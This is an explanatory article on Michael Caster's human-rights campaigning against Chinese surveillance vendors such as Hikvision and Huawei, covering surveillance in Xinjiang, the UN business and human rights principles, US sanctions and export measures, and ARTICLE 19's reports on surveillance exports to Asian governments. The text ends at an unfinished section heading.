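# Michael Caster on Chinese surveillance technology and its export

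## Michael Caster, the companies and surveillance in Xinjiang

Michael Caster is an American human rights researcher who writes about Chinese surveillance companies and the governments that buy from them. He heads the Global China Programme at ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression. He began his public case against the companies with a 2019 article urging a boycott over Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where the authorities have detained Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities on a very large scale. ARTICLE 19's later reports extend the argument to other parts of Asia and to Iran. Much of the argument depends on what the equipment does and who supplied it, which researchers have documented most closely in Xinjiang.

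### From legal aid to surveillance

Caster worked in legal aid before he turned to technology. He lived in China for two periods between 2008 and 2014, working with what his biographical note calls the underground human rights movement. In 2009 he, the Swedish activist Peter Dahlin and a few Chinese lawyers founded China Action, a small organisation in Beijing. It supported "barefoot" lawyers, who take on local cases of police and government abuse. According to its successor, Safeguard Defenders, China Action trained about 800 lawyers and filed about 1,000 lawsuits. It closed in 2016, after the authorities detained Dahlin and many of its staff and partners. Caster co-founded Safeguard Defenders, which launched publicly in 2017.

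His book of that year, *The People's Republic of the Disappeared*, collects first-person accounts of "residential surveillance at a designated location". The Diplomat's *Michael Caster on China's Forced Disappearances* (2018) explains that China wrote this form of secret detention into its Criminal Procedure Law in 2012, officially for suspects in state security, terrorism and serious bribery cases. Caster himself was never detained. In an interview with Safeguard Defenders (2017), he argued that the practice was worse than the unofficial "black jails" before it because the state was trying "to legalize the impermissible". He also thought the number of people detained mattered less than the planning behind the system.

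In *Autocrats Are Collaborating on Next-Generation Internet Controls. Michael Caster Unpacks the Implications* (2026), Caster argues that democracy groups should track the rules and institutions that governments copy from Beijing as well as the equipment they import.

### What the companies sell

This debate involves two kinds of product, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other. Cameras and video analytics are used to monitor physical places. Network equipment carries phone calls and internet traffic, and some of it can also monitor or block that traffic.

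Hikvision, the largest of the camera companies, sells cameras, access controls and policing systems. Its 2021 sales of $10.1 billion were about twice those of Dahua, its nearest rival, according to *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project. A research institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, founded Hikvision in 2001. CETC and four other state-owned corporations still hold more than 40 percent of the shares. Dahua and Tiandy, a smaller camera maker with customers in Iran, sell a similar range of products.

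Huawei and ZTE mainly build mobile and broadband networks. Both have offered equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the content of internet traffic as well as its addresses. Huawei is also partly in the camera business because it sells "safe cities", which are packages of cameras, video analytics, networks and a police command centre for city or national governments.

### From camera to police alert

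The details vary by vendor, but a face-recognition system in a safe city generally works like this:

1. A camera films a street or an entrance and sends the video over the network.
2. Software finds the faces in each frame. A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, having learned from many photographs to give similar lists to pictures of the same person.
3. The system compares that list with the lists for people on a police watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a threshold chosen by the operator counts as a match.
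4. The match sends an alert to the command centre or to an officer's phone, usually with the picture, the place and the time.
5. An officer decides whether to stop the person.

AI is used in the second step. It also labels number plates, clothing, beards and, in some Chinese products, ethnicity, so that police can search for them later. The threshold for a match is a policy choice. If a network checks a million faces a day and wrongly matches one in ten thousand, police get 100 false alerts daily. A stricter threshold reduces that number, but the system then misses more of the people police are looking for.

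A checkpoint makes the task easier, because an ID card supplies a name as well as a face. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, put her ID on a scanner at a shopping mall and looked into the camera. An alarm sounded and guards pulled her aside. Outside her own police precinct, she usually said she had left her ID at home and passed as a member of the Han majority, but this time she had forgotten to do so.

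Other software, called "one person, one file", combines sightings and records into a dossier on each resident. BusinessWorld reported that the earliest reference one researcher could find was a 2016 study for Shawan county in Xinjiang, which called for a system to "automatically identify and investigate key persons". Such plans show what officials hoped to buy, but the results could be much patchier. For ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020), researchers analysed some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents from across China and judged the coordination of the surveillance equipment "partial at best" and its effectiveness uncertain.

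### How the IJOP flags people

The cameras in Xinjiang feed a much wider police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which a CETC subsidiary supplied. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers use with it and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app. Human Rights Watch published the findings in May 2019 in *China’s Algorithms of Repression*.

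The platform takes in data from cameras, checkpoints and "wifi sniffers", devices that record the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. It also tracks electricity use and visits to petrol stations. Officials enter more details by hand during home visits, including a person's blood type and the colour of their car. The platform links all of this to the person's national ID number.

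It then looks for irregularities. It can flag people for using a phone registered to someone else, using more electricity than "normal", or leaving their registered area without police permission. The platform sends an "investigative mission" to an officer, who questions the person or their relatives, may search a phone, and reports back on whether the person seems suspicious. The app lists 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspect and 36 "person types" for special attention.

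Much of this needs no advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that the platform seemed to run largely on simple conditional rules, such as investigating a driver who is not the car's registered owner. It is unknown how far the central system goes beyond such rules, because the researchers had no password and saw only the app. Their work also shows that fragments of software can mislead people trying to identify suppliers. The app included log-in code from the face-recognition company Face++, but the code did not work, and the company said it had no relationship with the IJOP.

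Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) shows more clearly what a flag could lead to. It examines a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees in Aksu prefecture. The IJOP had flagged one detainee, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" after four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch rang the number and reached her sister. The authorities gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about a tenth of the detentions, and even in those cases they alleged no violence. The list came from an anonymous source, but Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as close relatives, and two outside experts judged it authentic.

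Officials, not the software, decided to detain people. One official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led colleagues to pick up drunkards and "people who are lazy". Later, worn out by the volume of alerts, officials asked leading questions and filled in the form. The IJOP supplied names to a campaign that already aimed to detain large numbers of people, and the system's accuracy may not have mattered much.

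### The Xinjiang contracts

Hikvision and Dahua won surveillance projects in Xinjiang worth more than 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, in 2016 and 2017. The figure comes from IPVM, an American research firm that covers the surveillance industry and is the source for much of Setiwaldi's account. Her briefing is advocacy and calls for sanctions, but tenders and leaked police files support many of its details.

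Five of Hikvision's contracts, all from 2017, were with public security authorities in the regional capital, Urumqi, and four counties. In one of those counties, Qaraqash, the company won a tender for some 35,000 cameras to watch streets, schools, offices, mosques and "re-education centers". The tender called for 4,835 cameras around the county's 967 mosques, and for video-conferencing equipment to broadcast official sermons. IPVM found that Hikvision both supplied and ran such systems. Also in 2017, Hikvision won a contract for IJOP equipment, including wifi sniffers. Leaked police reports from Kashgar prefecture record Hikvision devices picking out vehicles for an "anti-terrorism big data platform".

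There is less public detail about Dahua. IPVM's *Uyghur Students Targeted In PRC Police "Anti-Terrorism" Project* lists it among the companies whose products could recognise Uyghurs, with Dahua's sending "Uyghur warnings" to police.

### The UN assessment

In August 2022 the UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang. It wrote that the extent of arbitrary and discriminatory detention there "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity". That phrase refers to detention, in the context of wider restrictions on rights, though campaigners sometimes apply it to the surveillance. The office also found "key elements of a consistent pattern" of invasive surveillance, which could lead to a person's referral to a detention facility. It said that available descriptions suggested private security and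 technology companies had helped develop the surveillance system, but did not name any in that passage.

This is strong support, though only partly independent. The office interviewed former detainees itself, but its account of the IJOP draws on leaked documents and the Human Rights Watch study of the app. According to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*, China rejected the whole assessment as based on "disinformation and lies fabricated by anti-China forces" and maintained that its policies were counterterrorism.

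### Newer procurement records

Most of the contract evidence dates from 2016 to 2018. C4ADS, a research group in Washington, published newer evidence in Kondi (2026), *Monitoring the Frontier*, at the end of September 2026. Kondi searched government purchasing records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The regional counts in Tatlow and Feng (2026), *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, add up to 347,198 records, 900 more than the total Tatlow and Feng give. Xinjiang accounts for 112,077 of these records, and the Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary body that governs part of the region, for another 21,572.

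C4ADS filtered the records with 165 Chinese terms such as "facial recognition" and kept those containing at least two. Introvigne (2026) reports in *The Paper Trail of Repression* that this left 368 contracts in Xinjiang, with police listed as the buyer in 55. The three suppliers with the most contracts were a local technology company with 14, the regional branch of China Mobile with ten, and a communications company with seven. Camera makers are further down the supply chain, and Kondi says the Chinese manufacturers Hikvision and Uniview are still major producers of the equipment. A boycott or sanction aimed only at manufacturers would therefore miss many of the firms that sign the contracts.

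The 368 is probably an undercount. C4ADS warns that the most sensitive contracts may never appear on public websites, and that comparisons between regions are only indicative. The Xinjiang records also start in September 2020, after Hikvision and Dahua had won their largest known projects there. Purchase records do not show how police used what they bought.

### What the companies answer, and the standards that apply

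Hikvision has denied "any inappropriate actions in Xinjiang" and said it takes human rights very seriously. It has also said it does not know where and how its products are used, particularly when third parties sell them. This lack of knowledge is plausible for a camera that a distributor sells to a shop, but much harder to accept for a police project that Hikvision designed and operated.

Hikvision says only that it did not enter into the five police contracts with the intent to commit abuses. Pierre-Richard Prosper, the lawyer it hired to review them, found "concerning language" about Uyghurs and mosques, according to a leaked recording. He told the company, "We don't think you were responsible", but said it had missed warning signs. Hikvision has also repeatedly said that it phased out ethnic minority detection. IPVM then found a contract with a county government on the southern island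 of Hainan that included Uyghur detection in the "Standard Configuration", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). CETC did not reply to Human Rights Watch's questions about the IJOP.

Hikvision's point about intent does not settle the matter under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the main non-binding standard on companies' responsibility for abuses. They connect a company to harm in three ways:

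- It causes the harm when its own actions are enough to produce it, for example if its staff run a system that singles people out by ethnicity. It should stop and provide a remedy.
- It contributes when it helps or encourages someone else to do the harm, for example by tailoring software to a police request for ethnic alerts. It should end its part, press the other party to stop, and share in the remedy.
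- It is directly linked when the harm involves its products or services through a business relationship, without any contribution of its own. A camera that reaches the police through a reseller may be such a case. The company should use what influence it has and consider ending the relationship, but the principles do not require it to provide the remedy itself.

None of the three depends on intent. A company is supposed to find out which, if any, applies to it through human rights due diligence, its continuing work to find, prevent and account for business-related harm to people. OHCHR asked surveillance companies in particular to strengthen their assessment of such risks.

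Governments can take stronger measures, such as export controls and sanctions. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department, citing the repression in Xinjiang, added Hikvision, Dahua and six other technology companies to its Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive US goods and technology only under licence. The Hainan contract, signed in December 2022, still specified Hikvision equipment containing Nvidia hardware, although old stock might explain that. Global Magnitsky sanctions are asset freezes and visa bans on named people or organisations for serious human rights abuse or corruption. In 2019 Human Rights Watch asked governments to impose them on Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang, and on other senior officials. It also asked for export controls on the technology trade.

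## 2019: The call to end business in Xinjiang

Caster set out his case in the Guardian on 27 October 2019. The argument has three steps:

1. Companies must prevent human rights abuses connected with their business, and mitigate those they cannot prevent.
2. In Xinjiang the risk of involvement in abuse is too grave to mitigate.
3. All foreign companies there should therefore leave.

Most of the article concerns forced labour. The part on surveillance covers the German engineering group Siemens and its partnership with CETC, the military contractor behind the IJOP.

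The Siemens example does not fit the call to end business in Xinjiang well, because Siemens could close any offices it had there and still keep CETC as a partner. The partnership alone also does not show that Siemens technology ended up in a police system. The relevant facts under the UN Guiding Principles are what Siemens supplied to CETC and how CETC used it.

### From mitigating to leaving

The Guiding Principles include a step between "mitigate" and "leave" for a company that is only directly linked to abuse, such as a clothing brand whose supplier uses forced labour. According to the United Nations' official commentary, a brand without enough leverage to change what the supplier does should first try to gain more, perhaps by acting with other buyers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that leaving would do.

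Severity affects how long a company can wait for improvement, but whether the company has leverage is a separate question. Caster's second step therefore needs the further premise that foreign companies cannot change what happens in Xinjiang. Anti-Slavery International, a British campaign group, argues that they cannot, saying that suppliers there "will listen to the government, not global brands". This seems right for forced labour, because a supplier can shorten shifts when a customer insists but can hardly refuse workers whom the state has assigned to it.

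Another gap is that "all foreign companies" includes some with no known connection to any abuse. The Guiding Principles do not tell a company to leave a region merely because the government there commits serious crimes. The case for a complete exit depends on whether a company could find out if it was involved in abuse.

### Whether audits were possible

Companies usually check for forced labour by hiring an auditor, who inspects the factory and interviews workers. In *A Letter regarding Xinjiang from Adrian Zenz and Scott Nova*, Zenz and Nova (2020) asked audit firms to stop auditing factories in Xinjiang. Zenz studies China's policies towards minorities, and Nova runs the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group. They argued that workers who contradicted the official claim that there is no forced labour faced near-certain internment or worse, and that mass surveillance meant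 no auditor could promise them confidentiality. Auditors would hear that the work was voluntary whether or not it was, so the interviews were worthless as evidence. This argument ties surveillance to Caster's argument about labour much more closely than the Siemens partnership does.

Their main example is Hetian Taida, a clothing company with one factory inside an internment camp and another just outside it that employed released detainees. Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), an American certification body, gave the second factory a "gold" certificate. When asked how it had made sure that workers could speak freely, WRAP said it had taken no special measures. The US government banned imports from both factories on 30 September 2019, four weeks before Caster's article.

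The letter was advocacy, but the industry soon reached the same conclusion. In September 2020 five firms, including WRAP and the French inspection company Bureau Veritas, said they would no longer assess supply chains in Xinjiang, according to Human Rights Watch's *China's "Untenable Operating Environment" for Business in Xinjiang* (2020). The Better Cotton Initiative, which licenses cotton farms, ended its work there the next month. When Volkswagen later commissioned an audit in the region, a coalition statement published by the Uyghur Human Rights Project, *Coalition Calls on Industry to Cease Audits in Uyghur Region*, called it "absurd".

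Human Rights Watch did not go quite as far as Caster. It wanted companies still in Xinjiang to press the authorities to admit independent auditors and UN inspectors. It said companies and auditors should consider returning only after hearing freely from workers. It therefore treated withdrawal as a response to the lack of access, which companies could in principle reverse if access improved.

Overall, the later evidence supports Caster on farms and factories that rely on low-skilled labour. The evidence is weaker for a foreign business that employs a few specialists and buys nothing locally. His conclusion does not apply to Hikvision or Dahua, since they are Chinese companies working for Chinese police, and changing their behaviour would take other measures.

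### His remedies and the US listing

Caster proposed several:

- a global import blacklist
- bans on access to markets
- Magnitsky sanctions on officials and corporate leaders
- investigations
- penalties that would fund reparations for victims

Eighteen days earlier, on 9 October, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) had taken effect, naming 28 Chinese organisations. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang, including the regional Public Security Bureau and the police college. The other eight were companies, including Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii, the company behind Face++. The Bureau of Industry and Security described the police as "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy interests and the companies as "enabling" them.

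This was not on Caster's list, and it neither stopped imports from the 28 nor froze anyone's assets.

The United States later adopted some of the measures Caster wanted, according to Irwin's *U.S. Sanctions Tracker*. It banned imports of all cotton and tomato products from Xinjiang in January 2021. Under a law in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that goods from the region involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The United States also imposed Magnitsky sanctions on 12 officials and two organisations, the regional police and the Production and Construction Corps. It sanctioned the first four officials, including Chen Quanguo, in July 2020. As of July 2025, the tracker listed no surveillance vendor under Magnitsky sanctions and no measure that paid reparations.

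### What each tool would do to one sale

Suppose police outside China and the United States order Hikvision cameras made in China and pay for them in dollars through a local distributor.

| US measure | What it restricts | Effect on this sale |
|---|---|---|
| Import ban | Cameras entering the United States | None |
| Entity List | US-controlled parts and software going to Hikvision | None directly, though Hikvision may have to change components |
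| Procurement ban | Purchases by US federal agencies | None |
| Magnitsky sanctions on Hikvision | Dealings with the company that involve US persons, property or the US financial system | Could block the payment and frighten off the distributor |

The 2019 Entity List rule requires a licence when a listed company is the purchaser, an intermediate or final recipient, or the end user of goods under US export controls. An American firm needs a licence to sell Hikvision a chip, and the US government will presumably refuse it. The rule does not apply when Hikvision sells a finished camera to a foreign police force, because Hikvision is then the seller. The listing can therefore hurt Hikvision's exports only by making its products worse, scarcer or more expensive.

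It is unclear how much the listing affected the companies. In *The Case for Applying Global Magnitsky Sanctions Against Hikvision* (The National Interest, 2022), Georgetown University researcher Dahlia Peterson reports that Hikvision and Dahua said some chips would be hard to replace, but that they could substitute most US components with little effect on performance. She adds that the supply chain is too opaque to tell whether listed companies found new suppliers or still got US parts by other routes.

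Import and procurement bans would work if the buyer's own government adopted them, which Caster's proposed global blacklist would in theory ensure. But here the buyer is a government, and a government that wants the cameras is unlikely to ban them.

Magnitsky sanctions could affect the sale, depending on whom they name. Caster asked for sanctions on corporate leaders, but if the United States listed only a Hikvision executive, the company could keep selling. To block the payment, the US Treasury would have to put Hikvision itself on its Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. Even then, the buyer might be able to pay in yuan through a Chinese bank.

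### Should the United States sanction Hikvision?

In May 2022, the Biden administration was considering such a listing, and Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, urged it to stop. In *U.S. Sanctions on Hikvision Would Dangerously Escalate China Tech Tensions*, Bateman (2022) wrote that Hikvision arguably had the worst human rights record of any globally recognisable Chinese technology firm, but he objected to the size of the step. Hikvision had customers in more than 180 countries, and the most severe version of the sanctions could cut it off from reputable banks and from most trade with countries friendly to the United States. No global Chinese technology brand was on the SDN list at the time.

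He expected three kinds of damage. China would feel obliged to retaliate, perhaps by freezing the assets of a large American company. Congress would then demand the same treatment for Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and others. And foreign businesses, unable to predict where the sanctions would end, might start cutting technology ties between the two countries in advance. He saw little benefit to outweigh this damage, because China had kept to its policies in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong despite worldwide outrage. He preferred tighter export controls on products that need continuing support from the maker, such as business software, because a supplier can more easily keep those out of Xinjiang.

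The Uyghur Human Rights Project took the other side in *UHRP Applauds New Bill on Magnitsky Sanctions for Chinese Tech Companies* (2022). It backed a bill that would have given the Treasury 30 days to decide whether four companies met the criteria for sanctions: Hikvision, Dahua, the genetics company BGI, and Tiandy, which had just been added to the Entity List. The group's director, Omer Kanat, found it "shocking" that American companies could still do business with such firms. Export controls allow this because they do not stop Americans from buying a vendor's products. His colleague Louisa Greve wanted a complete "no-go zone", with no sales, investment or research partnerships, according to The China Project's *Activists call for complete ban on Hikvision, Dahua, and other firms*.

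Peterson also favoured sanctions, but for a more strategic reason. She thought the earlier Magnitsky listings had been largely symbolic, since the officials may rarely have travelled to the United States or done business there. Hikvision, by contrast, earned 27 percent of its revenue abroad, so sanctions could hurt it. She conceded that other Chinese companies could replace it in Xinjiang, and wanted the US government to warn them that they might be next, which is close to the chain of listings that Bateman feared.

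Hikvision replied that any sanctions should be based on "credible evidence and due process", Zhou and Jiang reported in the South China Morning Post.

This disagreement is partly about what sanctions are for. If the aim is to change policy in Xinjiang, Bateman has the better argument, because about three-quarters of Hikvision's revenue came from inside China and Chinese police had other suppliers. Kanat argues that Americans should not trade with companies involved in the abuse, whether or not Beijing changes course. If the aim is to limit sales to police forces elsewhere, an SDN listing is the only one of the four US measures that would do much. It would also risk retaliation. Bateman describes that risk well but cannot estimate its size, and he notes that Beijing had so far responded fairly cautiously to US technology restrictions.

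The request came up again in March 2023, when the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked President Biden to say within 120 days whether Hikvision qualified for sanctions, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Ask Biden Admin to Sanction Hikvision* (2023). More than two years later, Irwin's tracker still showed no such listing.

### Restrictions by December 2026

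The United States instead gradually closed off its own market. Congress had already barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment in 2018. In 2021 President Biden prohibited Americans from investing in Hikvision, and in March 2023 the Commerce Department added five of Hikvision's Xinjiang subsidiaries to the Entity List.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves communications equipment for sale, went further in 2022, when it banned new models from several Chinese makers, including Hikvision and Dahua. On 26 June 2026 it announced that it would also ban imports of more of their equipment, according to AsiaOne's *US bans imports of more Chinese technology goods* (2026). Mullick (2026) reports in *US expands ban on Chinese telecom equipment imports* that the wider ban includes older Hikvision products.

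Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also barred other brands' devices that contain smart components from companies on its security list. It first used the rule on 22 October, against a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, notes that the previous rules allowed such parts in otherwise lawful devices.

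Allied governments have mostly restricted their own purchases. Setiwaldi lists the main steps up to 2023. Britain promised a timeline for removing Hikvision and Dahua equipment from sensitive government sites, and Australia said it would remove the companies' cameras from government buildings after an audit found more than 900. Denmark's Capital Region stopped buying from Hikvision. All three cited security. Fewer institutions cited human rights. Norway's sovereign wealth fund did so when it sold its Hikvision shares in 2020, as did the European Parliament when it removed the company's fever-detecting cameras in 2021. This matters for Caster's argument because a government worried about its own data has no particular reason to care what police do with the same cameras elsewhere.

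Enforcement has been patchy too. Nearly 3,000 Hikvision and Dahua cameras turned up in US federal buildings after the purchasing ban, and several agencies, including the military, reportedly bought relabelled ones in 2021.

The bans may also have shifted some sales to other regions. IPVM found that Hikvision's sales fell in Europe and North America in 2022 and rose in Latin America and Asia, which Setiwaldi attributes partly to concern over security and human rights. Hikvision's cameras were already widely used in Asia. The review site Top10VPN scanned internet addresses in 2021 and found about 672,000 Hikvision camera networks in Vietnam, more than in any other country outside China.

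## 2024 and 2025: Chinese companies and digital repression in Asia

Caster's later work is about Asian governments that buy from Chinese companies. *The Digital Silk Road* (ARTICLE 19, 2024) covers Cambodia, Malaysia, Nepal and Thailand, and The Diplomat names Caster as its lead author. A second ARTICLE 19 report, published in 2025, covers Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam. Caster and his colleague Liu I-Chen presented it in interviews.

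The Digital Silk Road is the digital part of China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad. It covers networks, cloud services, surveillance systems and cooperation on internet rules. In its first ten years China signed technology agreements with more than 80 countries, according to CNAS's *Countering China's Digital Silk Road* (2025).

For the 2024 report, ARTICLE 19 collected cases from press reports and other open sources, then asked civil society experts in each country to check them and say which mattered most. This method is good for finding harm but poor for estimating how common it is, because the report would probably omit a camera system that worried no local activist. Some important details come from anonymous sources.

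### Are the companies arms of the Communist Party?

ARTICLE 19 argues that governments working with Chinese technology companies are "effectively in partnership with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. It first points to the Party organisations inside companies. Chinese law requires firms to provide the conditions for them, and by 2018 nearly 93 percent of the country's top 500 companies had one. ARTICLE 19 thinks the share is probably 100 percent by now, but cites no source for this.

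Having a Party organisation in a company does not show who makes the decisions. ARTICLE 19 itself mentions a Samsung semiconductor venture in Suzhou where every executive was a Party member in 2018, yet few people would call Samsung a proxy for Beijing.

Zhou Daiqi's role is better evidence. He was both a Huawei executive and the company's Party secretary, and he more often represented Huawei as Party secretary, especially at high-level talks and the signing of cooperation agreements. This suggests that the Party committee had a real part in Huawei's dealings with governments, but ARTICLE 19 gives no example of a contract that the committee imposed or changed.

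A 2020 Party directive told private firms to "unswervingly follow the Party" and to take part in Belt and Road projects. Caster described it to Ghost Island Media, a Taiwanese podcast network, as an explicit instruction to "the so-called private sector". He was more careful in an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Understanding the Digital Silk Road*, saying that people sometimes have to peel back several layers to find the Party's influence. That claim is easier to defend because it leaves open how much influence the Party has over each company.

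The legal argument rests mainly on Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts". ARTICLE 19 says this requirement applies to Chinese technology companies abroad. Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba say they are independent and would not collude with the Chinese government in gathering intelligence, but ARTICLE 19 calls these "empty assurances".

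That is only partly fair. A company may be promising to refuse requests from Chinese intelligence, which Article 7 makes hard to believe. But it may also be saying that it has never handed anything over, which could be true whatever the law requires. To disprove that, someone would need to find a request, a transfer of data or a witness, and ARTICLE 19 has none of these for the four countries. For instance, it says that Beijing might plausibly share data from Chinese payment apps with allied governments and that nobody can rule this out.

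The African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which China built, may be closer to a real case. Huawei servers there reportedly sent confidential information to China every night from 2012 to 2017, according to *Fear Won't Stop China's Digital Silk Road*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the fact that Huawei made the servers does not show who arranged the transfers.

### What Hikvision's ownership shows

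The evidence of state control is stronger for Hikvision than for Huawei. In CSIS's *Hikvision, Corporate Governance, and the Risks of Chinese Technology*, Anna Lehman-Ludwig shows that Hikvision's tie to CETC, the military contractor, goes beyond CETC's shareholding. Hikvision's chairman, Chen Zongnian, also headed the CETC institute that founded the company and was Party secretary of CETHIK, a CETC subsidiary that owns part of Hikvision. CETHIK counted Hikvision's employees and revenue as its own. These ties make it hard to accept Hikvision's description of itself as "independent".

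Lehman-Ludwig concludes that the Chinese government quite possibly has access to footage from Hikvision cameras. She bases this on the company's ties to the state and on a security flaw, made public in 2017, that let outsiders impersonate any user of a camera. Hikvision later patched the flaw. Chinese intelligence could have exploited it, but so could almost anyone else, and its existence does not show that Hikvision left it there on purpose.

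A buyer's risk depends largely on whether the supplier can get into the system after installing it. If the police keep footage on a closed network and allow no remote access, a Chinese intelligence request to the supplier will probably yield little. If the supplier stores the data or maintains the software remotely, Article 7 is a serious risk even without a known case of abuse.

Party control explains much less about repression by the buyers. A police force that wants to watch its own citizens can use Swedish or American cameras. ARTICLE 19 largely accepts this. It writes that China's influence may not be the main cause of declining internet freedom in Cambodia, and that Thailand's turn away from democracy began before the Digital Silk Road.

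### Four countries, and who supplied what

The 2024 report is mostly about networks, undersea cables and internet laws. On cameras and face recognition, it often has good evidence either of who supplied a system or that it was abused, but not both.

| Country | System | Supplier | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Face-recognition software | Megvii, which had a local distributor | Exports to Thailand, but no link to surveillance in the south |
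| Nepal | 1,249 police cameras in 2019 | Possibly Chinese, maker unknown | Many stand near Buddhist sites, though some may not work |
| Cambodia | At least 1,000 cameras for Phnom Penh | China, maker not named | Police probably receive the footage; no documented misuse |
| Malaysia | Police body cameras with face recognition | Yitu | Not fully rolled out |

The clearest abuses are in Thailand's far south, where most people are Malay Muslims and an insurgency has killed more than 7,000 people, mostly civilians. In 2019 the authorities ordered mobile users there to re-register their SIM cards with fingerprint and face data. Those who did not comply by mid-2020 risked losing their service. Elsewhere in Thailand, an ID card or passport was enough. The Cross Cultural Foundation, a Thai human rights group, has also documented forced DNA collection from Malay Muslims, often at checkpoints.

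ARTICLE 19 compares these measures with Xinjiang, but says there is "no evidence" that Thailand directly modelled them on China's. It does not name a Chinese supplier for the SIM or DNA programmes. Megvii marketed face recognition to the Thai police, and the US Treasury said in 2021 that the company had exported the software to Thailand. But this does not show that the software is used in the south, where the authorities deny using AI face recognition. They seem to want it, though. In 2020 the deputy prime minister told police there to speed up the introduction of AI cameras.

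In Nepal, Tibetan refugees are at risk, and Beijing has its own reasons for wanting them watched. Nepal and China have signed security and intelligence-sharing agreements since 2008. In an internal study, police planned more than 21,000 cameras for the Kathmandu Valley. The most concrete sign of Chinese involvement comes from a journalist who visited the police control room and saw a huge screen with Chinese text under the heading "China–Nepal". Procurement records are not public, and ARTICLE 19 admits that the rest is speculation.

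Caster told Hendrix that Nepal's relationship with China is a "quid pro quo" in which China gives development aid and Nepal adopts Beijing's position on Tibet and cracks down on Tibetans. If he is right, Beijing's influence comes mainly from the aid, so replacing the cameras would not remove it.

Cambodia comes closest to having a complete safe city. China supplied the Phnom Penh cameras from 2015 and provided the national police headquarters, whose command centre probably processes the footage. In 2021 police announced plans to extend the cameras nationwide with Chinese support. Anonymous sources told ARTICLE 19 they believed that Huawei and China's Ministry of Public Security had trained the police to run the system. The supply of cameras is reasonably well documented, but Huawei's role and any police use of the footage against a particular person are not.

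Cambodia also plans to monitor internet traffic. A decree from February 2021 would route all of it through a government-controlled National Internet Gateway, and officials could keep traffic data for a year. The government has not named the contractor, but local experts believe it is Huawei or ZTE.

In Malaysia, the Auxiliary Force, a company that trains auxiliary police, announced a partnership in 2018 with Yitu, a Chinese AI company, for body cameras that could recognise faces. The Malaysian police supplied the photographs for matching. The US later put Yitu on its Entity List because of the company's record in Xinjiang. That is a good reason to examine the deal, but ARTICLE 19 found no abuse in Malaysia.

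### Pakistan, Indonesia and Vietnam

ARTICLE 19's *Cybersecurity with Chinese Characteristics* (2025) is mainly about laws and government cooperation. Its most important surveillance case is Pakistan's Web Management System, which filters internet traffic. In January 2024 the telecoms regulator began an upgrade that included deep packet inspection at the points where traffic enters the country. By August the regulator had blocked more than 2,300 websites and 180 mobile apps, partly through this inspection. The sites it had earlier ordered blocked included critical news outlets and the websites of political parties.

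ARTICLE 19 thought the upgrade used Chinese technology, but found no public procurement records. Sandvine, a Canadian company, reportedly supplied the previous system in 2018. In July 2024, the regulator published a tender for a new firewall, then said the equipment was only for its own internal network.

Later investigations filled part of this gap. In September 2025, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025) listed Pakistan among the company's customers, along with Myanmar, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia. The company was Geedge Networks, not Huawei or ZTE. The French group Thales confirmed that Geedge was its client but denied any involvement in the surveillance function of Geedge's product.

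So ARTICLE 19 was probably right to suspect a Chinese supplier. But Amnesty International's *Pakistan*, based on a year-long investigation, traces the country's surveillance and censorship technology to companies from Germany, France, the United Arab Emirates, Canada and the United States as well as China. Removing the Chinese equipment would leave much of this supply chain in place.

The evidence on Indonesia is thin. ARTICLE 19 lists "surveillance infrastructure expansion" among its key findings there, but mostly describes training. Huawei has worked with the national cyber agency since 2019, running workshops on 5G security and on responding to cyberattacks. ARTICLE 19 warns that this closeness could give China hidden access to Indonesian networks. It does not report that anyone has found such access, and it does not identify a surveillance system that Huawei sold to the agency.

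The evidence that Vietnam borrowed Chinese rules is stronger than the evidence that it imported Chinese surveillance equipment. Its Ministry of Public Security acknowledged in 2017 that it had looked to China, among other countries, when drafting the Cybersecurity Law of 2018. A later decree requires social media platforms to verify users' identities and to let the authorities search their content. Chinese and Vietnamese police officials agreed in December 2023 on training and equipment for fighting high-tech crime, but ARTICLE 19 names no camera supplier. Top10VPN's count of Hikvision networks in Vietnam adds little, because an internet address does not show whether a camera belongs to the police or to a shop.

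### Publish the contract and study the risks first

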